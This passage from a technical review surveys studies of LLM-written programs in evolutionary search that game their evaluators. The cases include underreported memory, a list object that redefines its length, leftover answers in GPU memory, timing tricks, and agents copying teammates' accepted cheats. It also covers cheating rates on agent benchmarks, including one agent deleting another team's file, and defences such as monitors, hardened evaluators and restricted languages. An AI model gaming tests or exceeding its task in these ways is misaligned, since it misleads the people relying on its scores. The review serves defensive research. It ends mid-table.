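### Cache heuristics that broke the simulator's rules

In the CP-SynC-XL study, a reference checker could identify a wrong answer automatically, but some faults have to be found by reading the code. In *Vulcan*, Rohit Dwivedula and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin read the code of cache heuristics written by Claude Opus 4.5. A cache keeps recently used data in fast memory, and the heuristic chooses what to discard when the cache is full. The model could write any code for libCacheSim, an open-source cache simulator, and the evaluator tested each heuristic on ten recordings of disk use.

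In the first experiment, the evolutionary search described earlier, each of the fifty heuristics had to report the size of the records it kept per stored object. Some reported 16 bytes but used up to 40. The simulator uses this number to decide whether another object fits, so the cache held too many objects and could answer a larger share of requests.

This advantage shrinks as objects get larger. If each object takes 100 bytes plus 40 bytes of records, a cache that counts only 16 of those 40 bytes can hold (100 + 40)/(100 + 16) = 1.21 times as many objects as it should. For objects of 4,096 bytes, the ratio is 1.006. Data on disks usually comes in blocks of at least 512 bytes, for which the ratio is 1.05, so the extra room in these tests was probably small.

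The paper is inconsistent about how many heuristics had the fault. The earlier figure of all fifty comes from the appendix, while the main text mentions only "several". Both counts include the highest-scoring heuristic, so the search would have delivered a program that broke the memory limit.

The appendix and main text also give different scores. The appendix gives the improvement of 3% to 5.1% mentioned earlier and attributes part of it to the underreporting. The main text gives an improvement of 1.2% to 13.66% for the best heuristic after Dwivedula and colleagues corrected the reports by hand. The two ranges may measure different things, since correcting the fault should not have raised the score. At least some of the improvement was real, because it remained after the correction.

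In the second experiment, the coding agent Claude Code wrote ten heuristics. It could read the simulator's code and test its own work, and it averaged 57 tool calls per heuristic. None of the ten underreported its memory use, but four changed internal counters that heuristics are only allowed to read. In a related case described in the appendix, several heuristics, including the best, stored the current time in a field that the simulator maintains for its own use. Any other part of the simulator that relied on the field would get a wrong value.

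The heuristic with the second-highest score of the ten also contained a double free, an error in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice. This can crash the program or corrupt its data. The simulator removes an object either when the heuristic chooses one to discard or when the user deletes a particular object by its number. The evaluator only used the first method, and the error was in the code for the second, so more testing with the same evaluator would not have triggered it.

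The main text and appendix also report these results differently. The main text describes ten independent runs, in which the best heuristic improved on the simple rule by 0.2% to 23%, while the appendix describes ten rounds of one evolutionary process, with improvements of 36.4% to 46.8%. This discrepancy makes the gains less certain than the faults. Dwivedula and colleagues concluded that compiling and testing are not enough, and then designed a restricted language for generated heuristics.

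### Memory bugs and hidden crashes in systems code

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of *Barbarians at the Gate*, reports similar bugs in network code. The task was to improve a C++ program that controls how fast computers in a data centre send data. GPT-5, working inside ShinkaEvolve, wrote code that used items after deleting them, followed invalid pointers, and treated one type of data as another. Gemini 3's programs did not have these faults.

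ShinkaEvolve uses a program as a parent only if the evaluator has marked it correct, but a memory bug can remain hidden if the test does not run the code that contains it. Cheng and colleagues do not count the bugs, so their example does not give a false acceptance rate. They link the bugs to GPT-5's longer and more complex code. Length alone is a weak explanation for this task, because GPT-5's programs averaged 415 lines across three search systems and Gemini's averaged 387.

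In June 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues published a more systematic audit, *AIChilles*. They took the highest-scoring program from each combination of three evolutionary systems, two models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6) and five tasks in managing computer systems, 30 in all. For each program, they searched for valid inputs on which it did worse than the human-designed program it was meant to improve. A language model proposed the inputs, but the researchers confirmed a weakness only by running both programs.

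The search found 49 distinct weaknesses. In 25 cases the evolved program became much slower than the original, in 11 it used much more memory, in 6 it gave a worse answer, and in 7 it crashed or returned an invalid result. For example, a transaction scheduler written by GPT-5 stored every partial schedule it examined. Its memory use was manageable on the evaluator's small inputs but kept growing on larger ones.

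One of the crashes occurred in a program by Claude Opus 4.6 that balances the load on a large language model. Such a model can contain many sub-networks, called experts, and the balancer makes extra copies of the busiest ones. The original program recalculated the loads after adding each copy. The evolved program added copies in batches of up to 20, working down a list of the busiest experts. On a valid input with 8 experts and 288 copies, the list had only 8 entries, and the program crashed when it tried to read the ninth. On other inputs it ran but balanced the load badly, because it did not recalculate the loads within a batch.

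Zhou and colleagues also used the prompt to warn the model about all four kinds of weakness, but the new programs still had all four. The original evaluators could not penalise these faults because none of their test inputs exposed them.

### Estimating false acceptance

The audits give no single false-acceptance rate, partly because they count different things. CP-SynC-XL counts returned answers, of which between 7.5% and 48.1% were wrong. *Vulcan* counts whole programs, and a program may be faulty even if all its test answers were valid. In *AIChilles*, the search found correctness failures in at most 7 of the 30 programs (23%), but it may have missed failures in others. The inputs were also deliberately unfavourable, so the figure does not predict how often a program would fail in normal use.

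Small samples add to the uncertainty. If four out of ten heuristics alter read-only counters, the true rate for similar heuristics could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Peng and colleagues audited 90 runs and found no misuse of files and no recovery of the hidden instances. In three analyses, agents had tried to reconstruct the instances from the scores. In one, the agent claimed success, but only 1.1% of the item sizes were right, about as many as guessing would give. With no cases in 90 independent runs, the true rate of file misuse or of instance recovery could still be as high as about 3%.

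Most of these audits cover models that are no longer the newest. Wang, Song and colleagues describe theirs as a snapshot of late 2025. Newer models may misread fewer problem descriptions and write fewer memory bugs, but errors that the evaluator doesn't check for will still go undetected.

Evaluators often contain errors too. *Veritas* (November 2026) describes an audit of the evaluators in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. One language model read each evaluator's code and wrote answers designed to expose mistakes, and a second model tried to refute the first model's findings. In 27 of the 82 tasks, the evaluator accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. One evaluator compared five totals but not the individual records, so it gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to an unknown customer. Of the 158 findings the second model could not refute,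 91 made an evaluator too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Few of the tasks resemble heuristic design, but the errors are similar to the missing item check in the bin-packing example.

Even a rare false acceptance can decide the result of a search, because the search keeps the highest-scoring program. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Tal Oved and colleagues at IBM ran one evolutionary system 40 times on a transaction-scheduling task. Two of the runs (5%) ended with a program that scheduled only one transaction out of 100, and these programs scored far above all the valid ones. Someone who picked ten of the 40 runs at random and kept the highest-scoring program would have had a 44% chance of choosing a broken one, and would have chosen one for certain if they had used all 40.

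## Programs that score well by exploiting the evaluator

A program exploits its evaluator when it scores high through a loophole in the evaluator instead of by solving the problem. This is also called reward hacking. Examples are the program that scheduled one transaction out of 100 and the cache heuristics that under-reported their memory use.

A program can exploit the evaluator without anyone intending it to. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes an edit to a cache rule that accidentally deleted the code limiting how many results the program could keep. The new program kept everything, so it lost no information and got an artificially high score, because the evaluator did not check the length of the list. The researchers then changed the evaluator so that, if a program picks individual results, its output is marked invalid unless it contains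 exactly the permitted number of results, all different and all valid.

### How one loophole takes over a search

Even a rare false acceptance can decide which program wins. It can also fill the search with variants of the faulty program, because the system chooses parents by their scores.

Under FunSearch's rule, a group of programs with score s has weight e^(s/T), with T = 0.1 at the start. Suppose that there are 100 groups, that 99 of them are sound and score about the same, and that a loophole lifts the last one by Δ points. The inflated group's share of the draws is then

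e^(Δ/T) / (e^(Δ/T) + 99).

| Unearned lead, Δ | Share of parents from the inflated group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 99.6% |

A bin-packing program that reports one bin fewer than it used on every list has a lead of 1, so it would supply nearly all the parents from the next draw on.

Other systems choose parents by rank, so the size of a program's lead in score does not affect its chance of selection. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which coding agents write the candidate programs. Vesper keeps five populations, called islands, of up to five programs each. With probability 0.7 it takes the parent from the top fifth of an island, which is the single best program, and otherwise from the rest.

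Suppose that every child of an inflated program inherits the loophole and pushes out the worst sound program on its island.

| Inflated programs on the island | Chance that the next parent is inflated | Expected number of new programs until one more is inflated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.43 |
| 2 | 77.5% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 85% | 1.18 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 100% | – |

The last column adds up to 5.0, so about five new programs are enough to fill the island, or ten if only half of the children inherit the loophole. The five islands form a ring, and after every 50 programs Vesper copies the best ones to the neighbouring islands. A loophole found on one island therefore reaches two more in the first round of copying and the last two in the second. Even if it appears just after a round of copying, it should fill all five islands within roughly 125 programs. Vesper's runs with the stronger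 of its two models produced several hundred programs.

An exploit can also spread through the prompt, since evolutionary systems show the model earlier programs that scored well. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of copying among agents that share their work. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and was told not to cheat on the tests. When agents running gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% when the shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% when it showed only honest work.

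Marking cheats as rejected did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. This is a reason for evolutionary systems to leave rejected programs out of later prompts instead of only labelling them. The exact rates probably do not carry over to such systems, because an honest heuristic can earn a good score, while Vaid's honest agents could not pass the test. The rates also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

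Longer searches have more time to find loopholes. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. As the number of optimisation steps rose from 10 to 100, the share of cases in which only the visible score improved rose from 26.4% to 57.8%. This measure also counts ordinary overfitting and luck, so it overstates the number of loopholes. Asking the agent to criticise its own work cut the share by 17 to 19 percentage points in some experiments on GPU code. It had no consistent effect on contest problems that call for heuristics, and the share rose in some settings.

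This rise in cheating is not inevitable. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents rewrote their own working methods, and the researchers selected among them using a different signal from the one each agent was trying to improve. Later agents cheated less than earlier ones on 38 test cases from a type of task not used for selection. The researchers could not tell which rewrites were responsible.

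### Reviewing the evaluator before the run

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed eleven mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. One said that the system had created a new type of list "in which it updated the meaning of length". Python lets a program return an object that behaves like a list but reports an arbitrary length. If a bin-packing evaluator uses the reported length of the answer as the number of bins, a packing with four bins can be scored as having only one. The evaluator can prevent this by first copying the answer into ordinary data and counting the bins in the copy.

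A full AlphaEvolve run can take days and thousands of requests to the model, so such faults are best found early. The mathematicians' version of AlphaEvolve let users do a test run that used little compute and look at the scores and pictures of the results. It also had a critique agent, a language model that checked the whole set-up against a list of known loopholes and flagged any it found.

Bäuerle and colleagues found the critique agent effective against common loopholes, though they give no detection rate. New loopholes still appeared often during the runs. One user said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users responded by running a short experiment, closing the loophole and starting again, much as the Gemini probe researchers advise.

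Reviewers can also attack an evaluator, which can find loopholes that are missing from a list of known ones. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 computer tasks for AI agents and found that current models could cheat on 323 of them (16%) given only the task description. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which three models were explicitly asked to cheat on 1,860 tasks without seeing the evaluators' code. They succeeded on 409 (22%).

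Both studies propose repeated rounds of attack and repair, because one repair is often not enough. In one task from the second audit, agents could fool the evaluator with a fake package, a fake process or a fake program, and blocking one of these left the other two usable. A failed attack during an audit is weak evidence that the evaluator is secure, because a long search makes many more attempts than an audit does.

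### Repairing the evaluator during the search

Some loopholes are found only when a second, correct evaluator gives a different score from the first. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) set up this comparison in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, two geometry tasks with incomplete evaluators, and periodically rescored some of its answers with a correct evaluator that the model could not change.

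One task, the Heilbronn problem, was to place eleven points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. The weak evaluator counted the points and checked that their coordinates were finite, but not that the points lay inside the triangle. The model soon wrote a program that placed the points far outside it. The other task was to pack 26 circles in a square.

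| Task | What the weak evaluator missed | Score from the weak evaluator | Score from the sound one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | Points outside the triangle | 0.027076 | 0 |
| Circle packing, at first | Circles that overlap or stick out of the square | 35.459643 | 0 |
| Circle packing, after one repair | Overlaps smaller than 10⁻⁸, when the task allowed only 10⁻¹² | Above zero | 0 |

An upper limit on the sum of the radii would have exposed the second case. The circles' total area cannot exceed the square's, so π(r₁² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (r₁ + … + r₂₆)² is at most 26 times the sum of the squared radii, and therefore at most 26/π. The sum of the radii therefore cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88.

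No such limit would have exposed the Heilbronn cheat, because its score of 0.027076 was lower than the 0.036082 that the model later reached without exploiting the evaluator. High scores are therefore an unreliable guide to which programs need closer checking.

Whenever the two evaluators disagreed on an answer, Luo and colleagues' system added it to a list of test cases. The model could then propose a change to the weak evaluator. The system accepted the change only if the weak evaluator agreed with the sound one on more of the listed cases and still handled earlier cases correctly. After two such repairs, the circle-packing search reached a valid score of 2.635983, about as good as AlphaEvolve's.

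The third row of the table shows the limit of this method. The first repair added the missing checks but set the tolerance too loosely, and the mistake went unnoticed until a program exploited it. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, agreement on the cases seen so far does not guarantee that the evaluator will be correct on future ones. The method also needs a sound evaluator to begin with. If that evaluator is fast, developers can use it throughout, so repair is more useful when the sound evaluator is a slow simulation or a service that accepts only a few submissions.

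### A second agent that reads the code

In Vesper, a second agent reads each program after the evaluator has scored it and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs flagged as exploits cannot become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on packing 26 circles, with two runs for each row of the table. The second agent always used gpt-5.1-codex-mini, the weaker of the two models that wrote programs.

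| Model writing the programs | Could read records of earlier attempts | Second agent | Programs per run | Flagged | Highest score recorded | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | On | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | On | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | Off | 742 | – | Over 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | Off | 452 | – | Over 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 |
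| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | On | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.61232 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | On | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | Off | 90 | – | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | Off | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

The highest score recorded in the stronger model's runs was an impossible one of more than ten billion without the second agent, and a believable one with it. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the weaker model did not exploit the evaluator. The last two rows support this, since they show no impossible score even without the second agent.

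However, the second agent did not lead to better packings. Ishibashi and colleagues credit it with improving the stronger model's results, but in their table the best valid score is the same or lower. The agent used part of a fixed budget to read the code, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. Ishibashi and colleagues also removed the impossible scores from the unchecked runs by discarding everything above 3, which takes almost no computation. This rule discards no valid packings, because none can score above 2.88, but it would miss a false score of 2.7.

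The unchecked runs still found excellent packings, although the takeover calculation implies that inflated programs should have supplied most of the parents. The good packings may have come before the inflated programs, or the agents may have rewritten inflated parents into programs with legitimate scores. Two runs per row are too few to tell which happened.

The reader flagged the stronger model's programs about twice as often when the model could see the records of earlier attempts. The difference may be chance. It would fit Vaid's finding that agents copy cheats, but flagged programs were not supposed to enter the records, so the agents could have copied only cheats the reader had missed.

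Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how many programs were wrongly flagged or how many cheating programs were missed. Other evidence suggests that automated monitors miss some cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its own tests of AI models. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used examples of cheating identified by people to estimate how much the monitor missed. It treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds.

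### Keeping the answers out of reach

The best-known case of evaluator exploitation in code optimisation dates from February 2025, when the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer. The system used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, which are short programs that run on graphics processors. Import AI (2025) reported that the company announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard code, and that an outside user then examined some of the kernels and found that they were bogus.

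In a correction quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana AI blamed "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a common loophole that fits this description. The evaluator first computes the right answer with trusted code and leaves it in memory. A kernel that does nothing, and therefore runs very fast, then gets the same piece of memory for its output, and the evaluator finds the right answer there.

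The direct remedy is to store the trusted answer where the candidate's output can never be written. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes an evaluator that does this and also inspects each program before compiling it, rejecting any that tampers with the timer or the evaluation code. The prompt also asks the model not to cheat, but enforcement does not depend on that request.

An evaluator that protects its correctness check can still be cheated on timing. In tests for *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a set of kernel-writing tasks, agents wrote code that saved its result during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs. Other programs postponed the calculation until the timer had stopped. The benchmark's evaluator now looks for such tricks, for example by checking that an output contains actual numbers rather than an object that would calculate them later.

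Google Cloud publishes a list of precautions for AlphaEvolve's users, but no measurements of their effects. For each precaution, the table lists a case that it could catch and one that it would miss.

| Precaution | Could catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban commands that reach the operating system, inspect other code or run text as code | A program that searches the machine for stored answers | The redefined length, which needs none of these commands |
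| Confirm that the code outside the editable region is unchanged | The OpenEvolve edits that spread into the test code | The program that kept everything, if the deleted code was inside the region |
| Run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs | A program that relies on lucky random choices | Any cheat that works the same way every time |
| Distrust a program that finishes within microseconds | A hard-coded answer | A hard-coded answer returned after a pause |
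| Keep the scoring code in a separate file, hidden from the model | A program written around a known gap in the scoring | A gap found by accident or by trial and error |
| Retest the winner on held-out data | A program fitted to the test instances | A program that overfills bins on every list |

The last row matters because developers often rely on held-out instances to expose a bad winning program. If the same faulty evaluator scores the held-out lists, the loophole still works. Hiding the scoring code is also a weak defence by itself, since the models in both audits of agent tasks cheated without seeing it.

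Two of the precautions can reject legitimate heuristics. Packing six items may take only microseconds, and simulated annealing gives different answers on each run unless the evaluator fixes the random seed, which Google Cloud also recommends.

The same guide warns that when a score adds up several measurements, the search may raise the one that is easiest to improve and neglect the rest. Google Cloud suggests lowering that measurement's weight, and finding the right weight may take two or three trial runs.

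### Checking the winner exactly

Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* they describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. Some evaluators relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models. Others checked only separate points when a condition, such as a function being positive, had to hold everywhere.

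As a made-up example of the second kind of flaw, suppose that a function must be positive from 0 to 1 and the evaluator tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at all eleven points, but it equals −1 halfway between them.

Testing more points helps only until the search finds a function that dips between the new ones. An exact check needs a limit on how fast the function can change. If the function's slope is never steeper than L and the points are a distance h apart, the function can fall by at most Lh/2 between a point and the middle of the gap, so it must stay positive if its value at every tested point is greater than Lh/2. For cos(20πx), L is 20π and h is 0.1, so the values would have to exceed 3.14. They are only 1, so the check rejects the function.

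Testing could not prove AlphaEvolve's answer correct when it was meant to hold in infinitely many cases. One problem was to find the smallest set of points in a finite grid that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve's programs had to build such sets for grids of many sizes, and the evaluator tested them on a selection of those sizes. For promising programs, the researchers asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, to prove a formula for the size of the set, and compared the formula with the set sizes they had counted. In one three-dimensional case, another system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a proof that a computer could check line by line. In four dimensions, the argument was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare, so the researchers checked the proof by hand. They also checked the five-dimensional proof by hand.

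Exact checks at the end of a search keep faulty programs from being published, but they don't stop the search from building on them. If programs that exploit a loophole dominate the population by then, rejecting the best one may leave only related programs that exploit the same loophole. Checking each new top-scoring program as soon as it appears wastes less of the run.

### How often current models cheat

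In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). For eight of the models, the table gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
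| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the GPT and Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the other four come from an InternetUA news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

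These rates are for agent tasks in general, not for writing heuristics. In one of Faisal's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is a serious fault, but it is weak evidence of whether the same model would redefine the length of a list. The models' ranking also changes with the task. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and several OpenAI models often did, but in an earlier study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

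Even the lowest rate in the table, 0.8%, would be high for an evolutionary search. If each candidate independently had a 0.8% chance of exploiting the evaluator, the chance of at least one such program would be 55% among 100 candidates (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) and more than 99.9% among 1,000. Choosing a model that exploits the evaluator less often delays the first program with an inflated score, but the evaluator still has to reject that program.

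## Stronger checks and what they cost

A score covers only the instances and measurements the developer chose. Stronger checks restrict what a candidate can do, add tests written by a model, test the evaluator itself, or prove that a property holds for every input. They take extra work and computing time, and some rule out good heuristics.

### A language without pointers or endless loops

Testing missed a memory error in one of the cache heuristics described earlier. *Vulcan* addresses this problem with Anvil, a small programming language based on C++ in which the model must write its heuristics. An Anvil program can use numbers, arithmetic, conditions, mathematical functions and loops with a fixed limit. The compiler rejects the constructs in the table.

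| Anvil has no | So a program cannot |
|---|---|
| Pointers or arrays | Read or write memory that does not belong to it |
| Heap allocation (requesting memory while running) | Release memory twice or use more and more of it |
| Recursion or unbounded loops | Run forever |

Turing's proof that no general test for endless programs exists is no obstacle here, because nobody can write an endless loop in Anvil.

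Many heuristics need statistics about the past, such as how often users have recently requested an object, and Anvil alone cannot store them. Developers therefore supply trusted functions that track moving averages, percentiles and similar statistics, and the model chooses which to use. Anvil's guarantees hold only if these functions are also safe, so someone has to check them once.

The guarantees do not cover quality. A heuristic that gives every object the same score is valid Anvil, although it ranks none above another. A program that is certain to stop may take far too long. Six nested loops of 1,000 steps each make 10¹⁸ steps, or about 30 years at a billion steps per second. The evaluator for Anvil's cache heuristics still had a time limit of 100 seconds. The listed guarantees also do not cover division by zero, the fault that crashed the earlier program.

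### How much freedom to leave the model

Dwivedula and colleagues also tried a much tighter restriction. A standard rule picked eight objects from the cache, and the model's function could only choose which of the eight to discard. The standard rule was either FIFO, which discards the oldest object, or LRU, which discards the one unused for longest. None of the generated functions had a safety fault, but they hardly improved on the standard rules. The table shows how much each heuristic reduced cache misses compared with FIFO, across ten recordings of disk use.

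| Heuristic | Reduction in misses |
|---|---|
| LRU | 0.04% to 7.53% |
| Best generated choice among eight objects picked by LRU | 0.05% to 7.76% |
| Best generated choice among eight objects picked by FIFO | 0.01% to 0.19% |
| Best heuristic from the unrestricted search, after corrections by hand | 1.2% to 13.66% |

Vulcan restricts the model less. The model writes a function that either scores every object or returns a single number, such as a code for the next action. Dwivedula and colleagues tested Vulcan on 32 combinations of web-cache recording, cache size and object size, with a separate search for each. The generated heuristic beat all nine existing methods on two of the 32 and came in the top three on 13. These results are not directly comparable with those of the eight-object experiment, which used different recordings. The final scores covered the whole recording, including the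 first million requests, which the search had used.

Simulations took about 13 times as long with the cache heuristics as with LRU, although sampling a few objects instead of ranking them all cut one heuristic's time to a third. The 32 searches cost $272 in requests to the model and used 85 hours of processor time.

The restriction did not visibly worsen results on the earlier problem of finishing a job by a deadline on cheap cloud machines. In simulations, the Anvil heuristic saved 4.9 times as much money as the best hand-written rule and 1.7 times as much as a heuristic from an unrestricted search of the same length. The search cost $11, and the developers had to write 62 lines of code to connect the heuristic to the scheduler.

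When the job could also move between regions, the Anvil heuristic saved about 7% less than the unrestricted one. In this case the developers had to split the decision into two functions, one that determines whether to move and one that then selects the region. The first function's result cannot depend on whether an attractive region is available, which may explain part of the loss. Each comparison appears to use one search per method, so some of the differences may also be due to chance.

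### Proving feasibility in a data network

Anvil makes a heuristic safe to run but does not enforce the constraints of a particular problem. *From Intents to Algorithms* (Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz, 2026) presents a system that enforces such constraints for networks carrying data between a telecoms operator's sites. Each request asks for a certain bandwidth between two sites and has a priority and a maximum delay. The candidate supplies only two scoring functions, one to order the requests and one to rank the possible paths for each.

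Trusted code, called the allocator, does the rest. It lists up to four paths for each request and removes those that are too slow. It then tries the others in the candidate's order and accepts a path only if every link on it satisfies

l + b ≤ C,

where l is the link's current load, b is the bandwidth of the new request and C is the link's capacity. If no link is overloaded at the start, none is overloaded after the first accepted request, and so on through the list. The result is therefore feasible for any scoring functions, even random ones. The proof assumes that the listed paths are correct and that nothing else changes the loads between the test and the update.

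This is the same principle as the skeletons described earlier, with the assumptions written out. In one test, all 1,536 runs were feasible, as the proof requires, but the quality of the results varied. The next table shows the total priority of the accepted requests as a percentage of the best possible total, averaged over 150 cases on a 28-site network.

| Method, all with the same allocator | Share of the best possible total |
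|---|---|
| Requests in order of arrival, on the shortest path | 80.5% |
| Highest priority first | 94.0% |
| Random search over scoring functions | 95.2% |
| Evolutionary search over scoring functions | 95.8% |

An exact solver supplied the best possible totals. Comparing a heuristic's totals with these shows how much it could still improve, while an ordinary score shows only which heuristic is better. But this works only on small instances. With a two-second limit, the solver proved its answer optimal in all five cases with 56 sites, three of five with 84, one of five with 112 and none with 168.

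The published experiments used no language model. The evolutionary search only adjusted ten numbers in fixed scoring functions. Ojaghi and colleagues have designed checks for code written by a model. These would limit the code's length and operations, and test it on small, awkward cases for invalid numbers, errors and overruns. The evaluator would also give the model a list of important requests that the exact solver had accepted and the candidate had rejected. They have not yet tested the checks or this feedback with generated code.

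### Estimating which generated tests to trust

The allocator relies on constraints that people have written into trusted code. If no such code exists, a language model can write the tests, but they may be wrong as well. Bouscary and Amin (2026), in *OptiHive*, estimate which programs to trust by comparing many of them. OptiHive has four steps:

1. A language model writes a batch of solvers, instances and tests, each without seeing the others. A test decides whether an answer obeys the constraints and reports its objective correctly.
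2. The system runs every solver on every instance and every test on every answer.
3. It removes solvers, instances and tests until no remaining combination crashes or gives unreadable output, while keeping as many as possible.
4. It estimates how often each solver gives valid answers and how reliable the tests are, then selects a solver.

The last step is difficult because the system has no record of which answers are valid. The system starts with guessed error rates and uses them to calculate the probability that each answer is valid. It then uses these probabilities to calculate better error rates, and repeats both calculations until the results barely change. Statisticians call this method expectation–maximisation.

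As a simplified example, suppose that a valid answer passes each test with probability 0.95 and an invalid one with probability 0.3. An answer passes four of five tests. If half of the solver's answers are valid, the probability that this one is valid is

0.5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7) = 0.88.

If only a tenth of the solver's answers are valid, the same test results give 0.44. OptiHive's real model also accounts for some answers being harder to judge than others, which leads the tests to make mistakes on the same answers.

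The method needs an initial assumption that tests rarely reject valid answers. Without it, the results would fit just as well with the labels "valid" and "invalid" swapped. Finally, the system selects the solver with the best expected objective value, after applying large penalties for invalid and missing answers.

Bouscary and Amin counted a solver as optimal only if it gave optimal answers to all of their own test instances. The table compares a single generated solver with the one OptiHive chose from 50, using 50 instances and 50 tests.

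| Problem | Single solver optimal | OptiHive's choice optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery routes with a distance limit | 40% | 97.0% |
| Delivery routes around obstacles | 5% | 92.1% |
| Choosing transmitters to cover moving clients | 3% | 64.1% |

The improvement comes mainly from having 50 solvers to choose from. If 5% of solvers are optimal, the chance that 50 random ones include at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92.3%, so selection on the obstacle problem was almost perfect. On the problem with moving clients, perfect selection would have reached 78.2%. All the draws for each problem came from one pool of 100 solvers, only about five of which were optimal on the obstacle problem, so a new pool could give a noticeably different result.

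Using 50 solvers, 50 instances and 50 tests takes 150 requests to the model, 2,500 solver runs and up to 125,000 test runs. The prompt limited each solver run to five seconds, so the solver runs could take about three and a half hours on one processor, though they can run in parallel. Using more than about five tests added little on the delivery problems.

### When solvers and tests share a mistake

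OptiHive depends on tests being easier to write than solvers. Valid tests for the problem with moving clients were hard to write, and when a weaker model wrote them, the share of optimal choices fell from 64.1% to 19.7%. When the weaker model wrote the instances instead, the share fell to 23.5%, partly because most of those instances had no solution.

A shared misreading is more serious. If most of the solvers and four of the five tests omit the earlier rule that two chemicals must never share a bin, a packing that breaks the rule passes four tests, and the calculation above gives it a 0.88 probability of being valid. A solver that obeys the rule may need an extra bin, so the final selection favours one that breaks it.

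Bouscary and Amin found a related effect on hard problems, where many solvers agreed on the same wrong answers and adding more solvers could make the selection worse. They wrote their problems to avoid ambiguity, so they did not measure misread descriptions. Using several models to write the tests may not help much, since the models in the CP-SynC-XL audit often misread descriptions in the same way.

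*CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026) lets the model reject a faulty test. Three agents each describe a problem in MiniZinc, and three others write checkers from the problem text alone, so that a mistake in a description cannot influence them. Each description must first pass checks of its syntax, ability to produce a solution and output format. The three checkers then vote on its solution. If most reject the solution, the agent that wrote the description can revise it or decide that the checkers are wrong. Finally, three selection agents read the descriptions, checkers and votes, and choose a description by majority.

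The full system solved 77.7% of 100 problems with DeepSeek-V3, compared with 56.7% for an earlier system, CP-Bench. With Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, the figures were 86.3% and 84.3%. Song and Cohen also ran their system on two other models with parts of it switched off, to see which parts mattered.

| Version | Qwen3-Next | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
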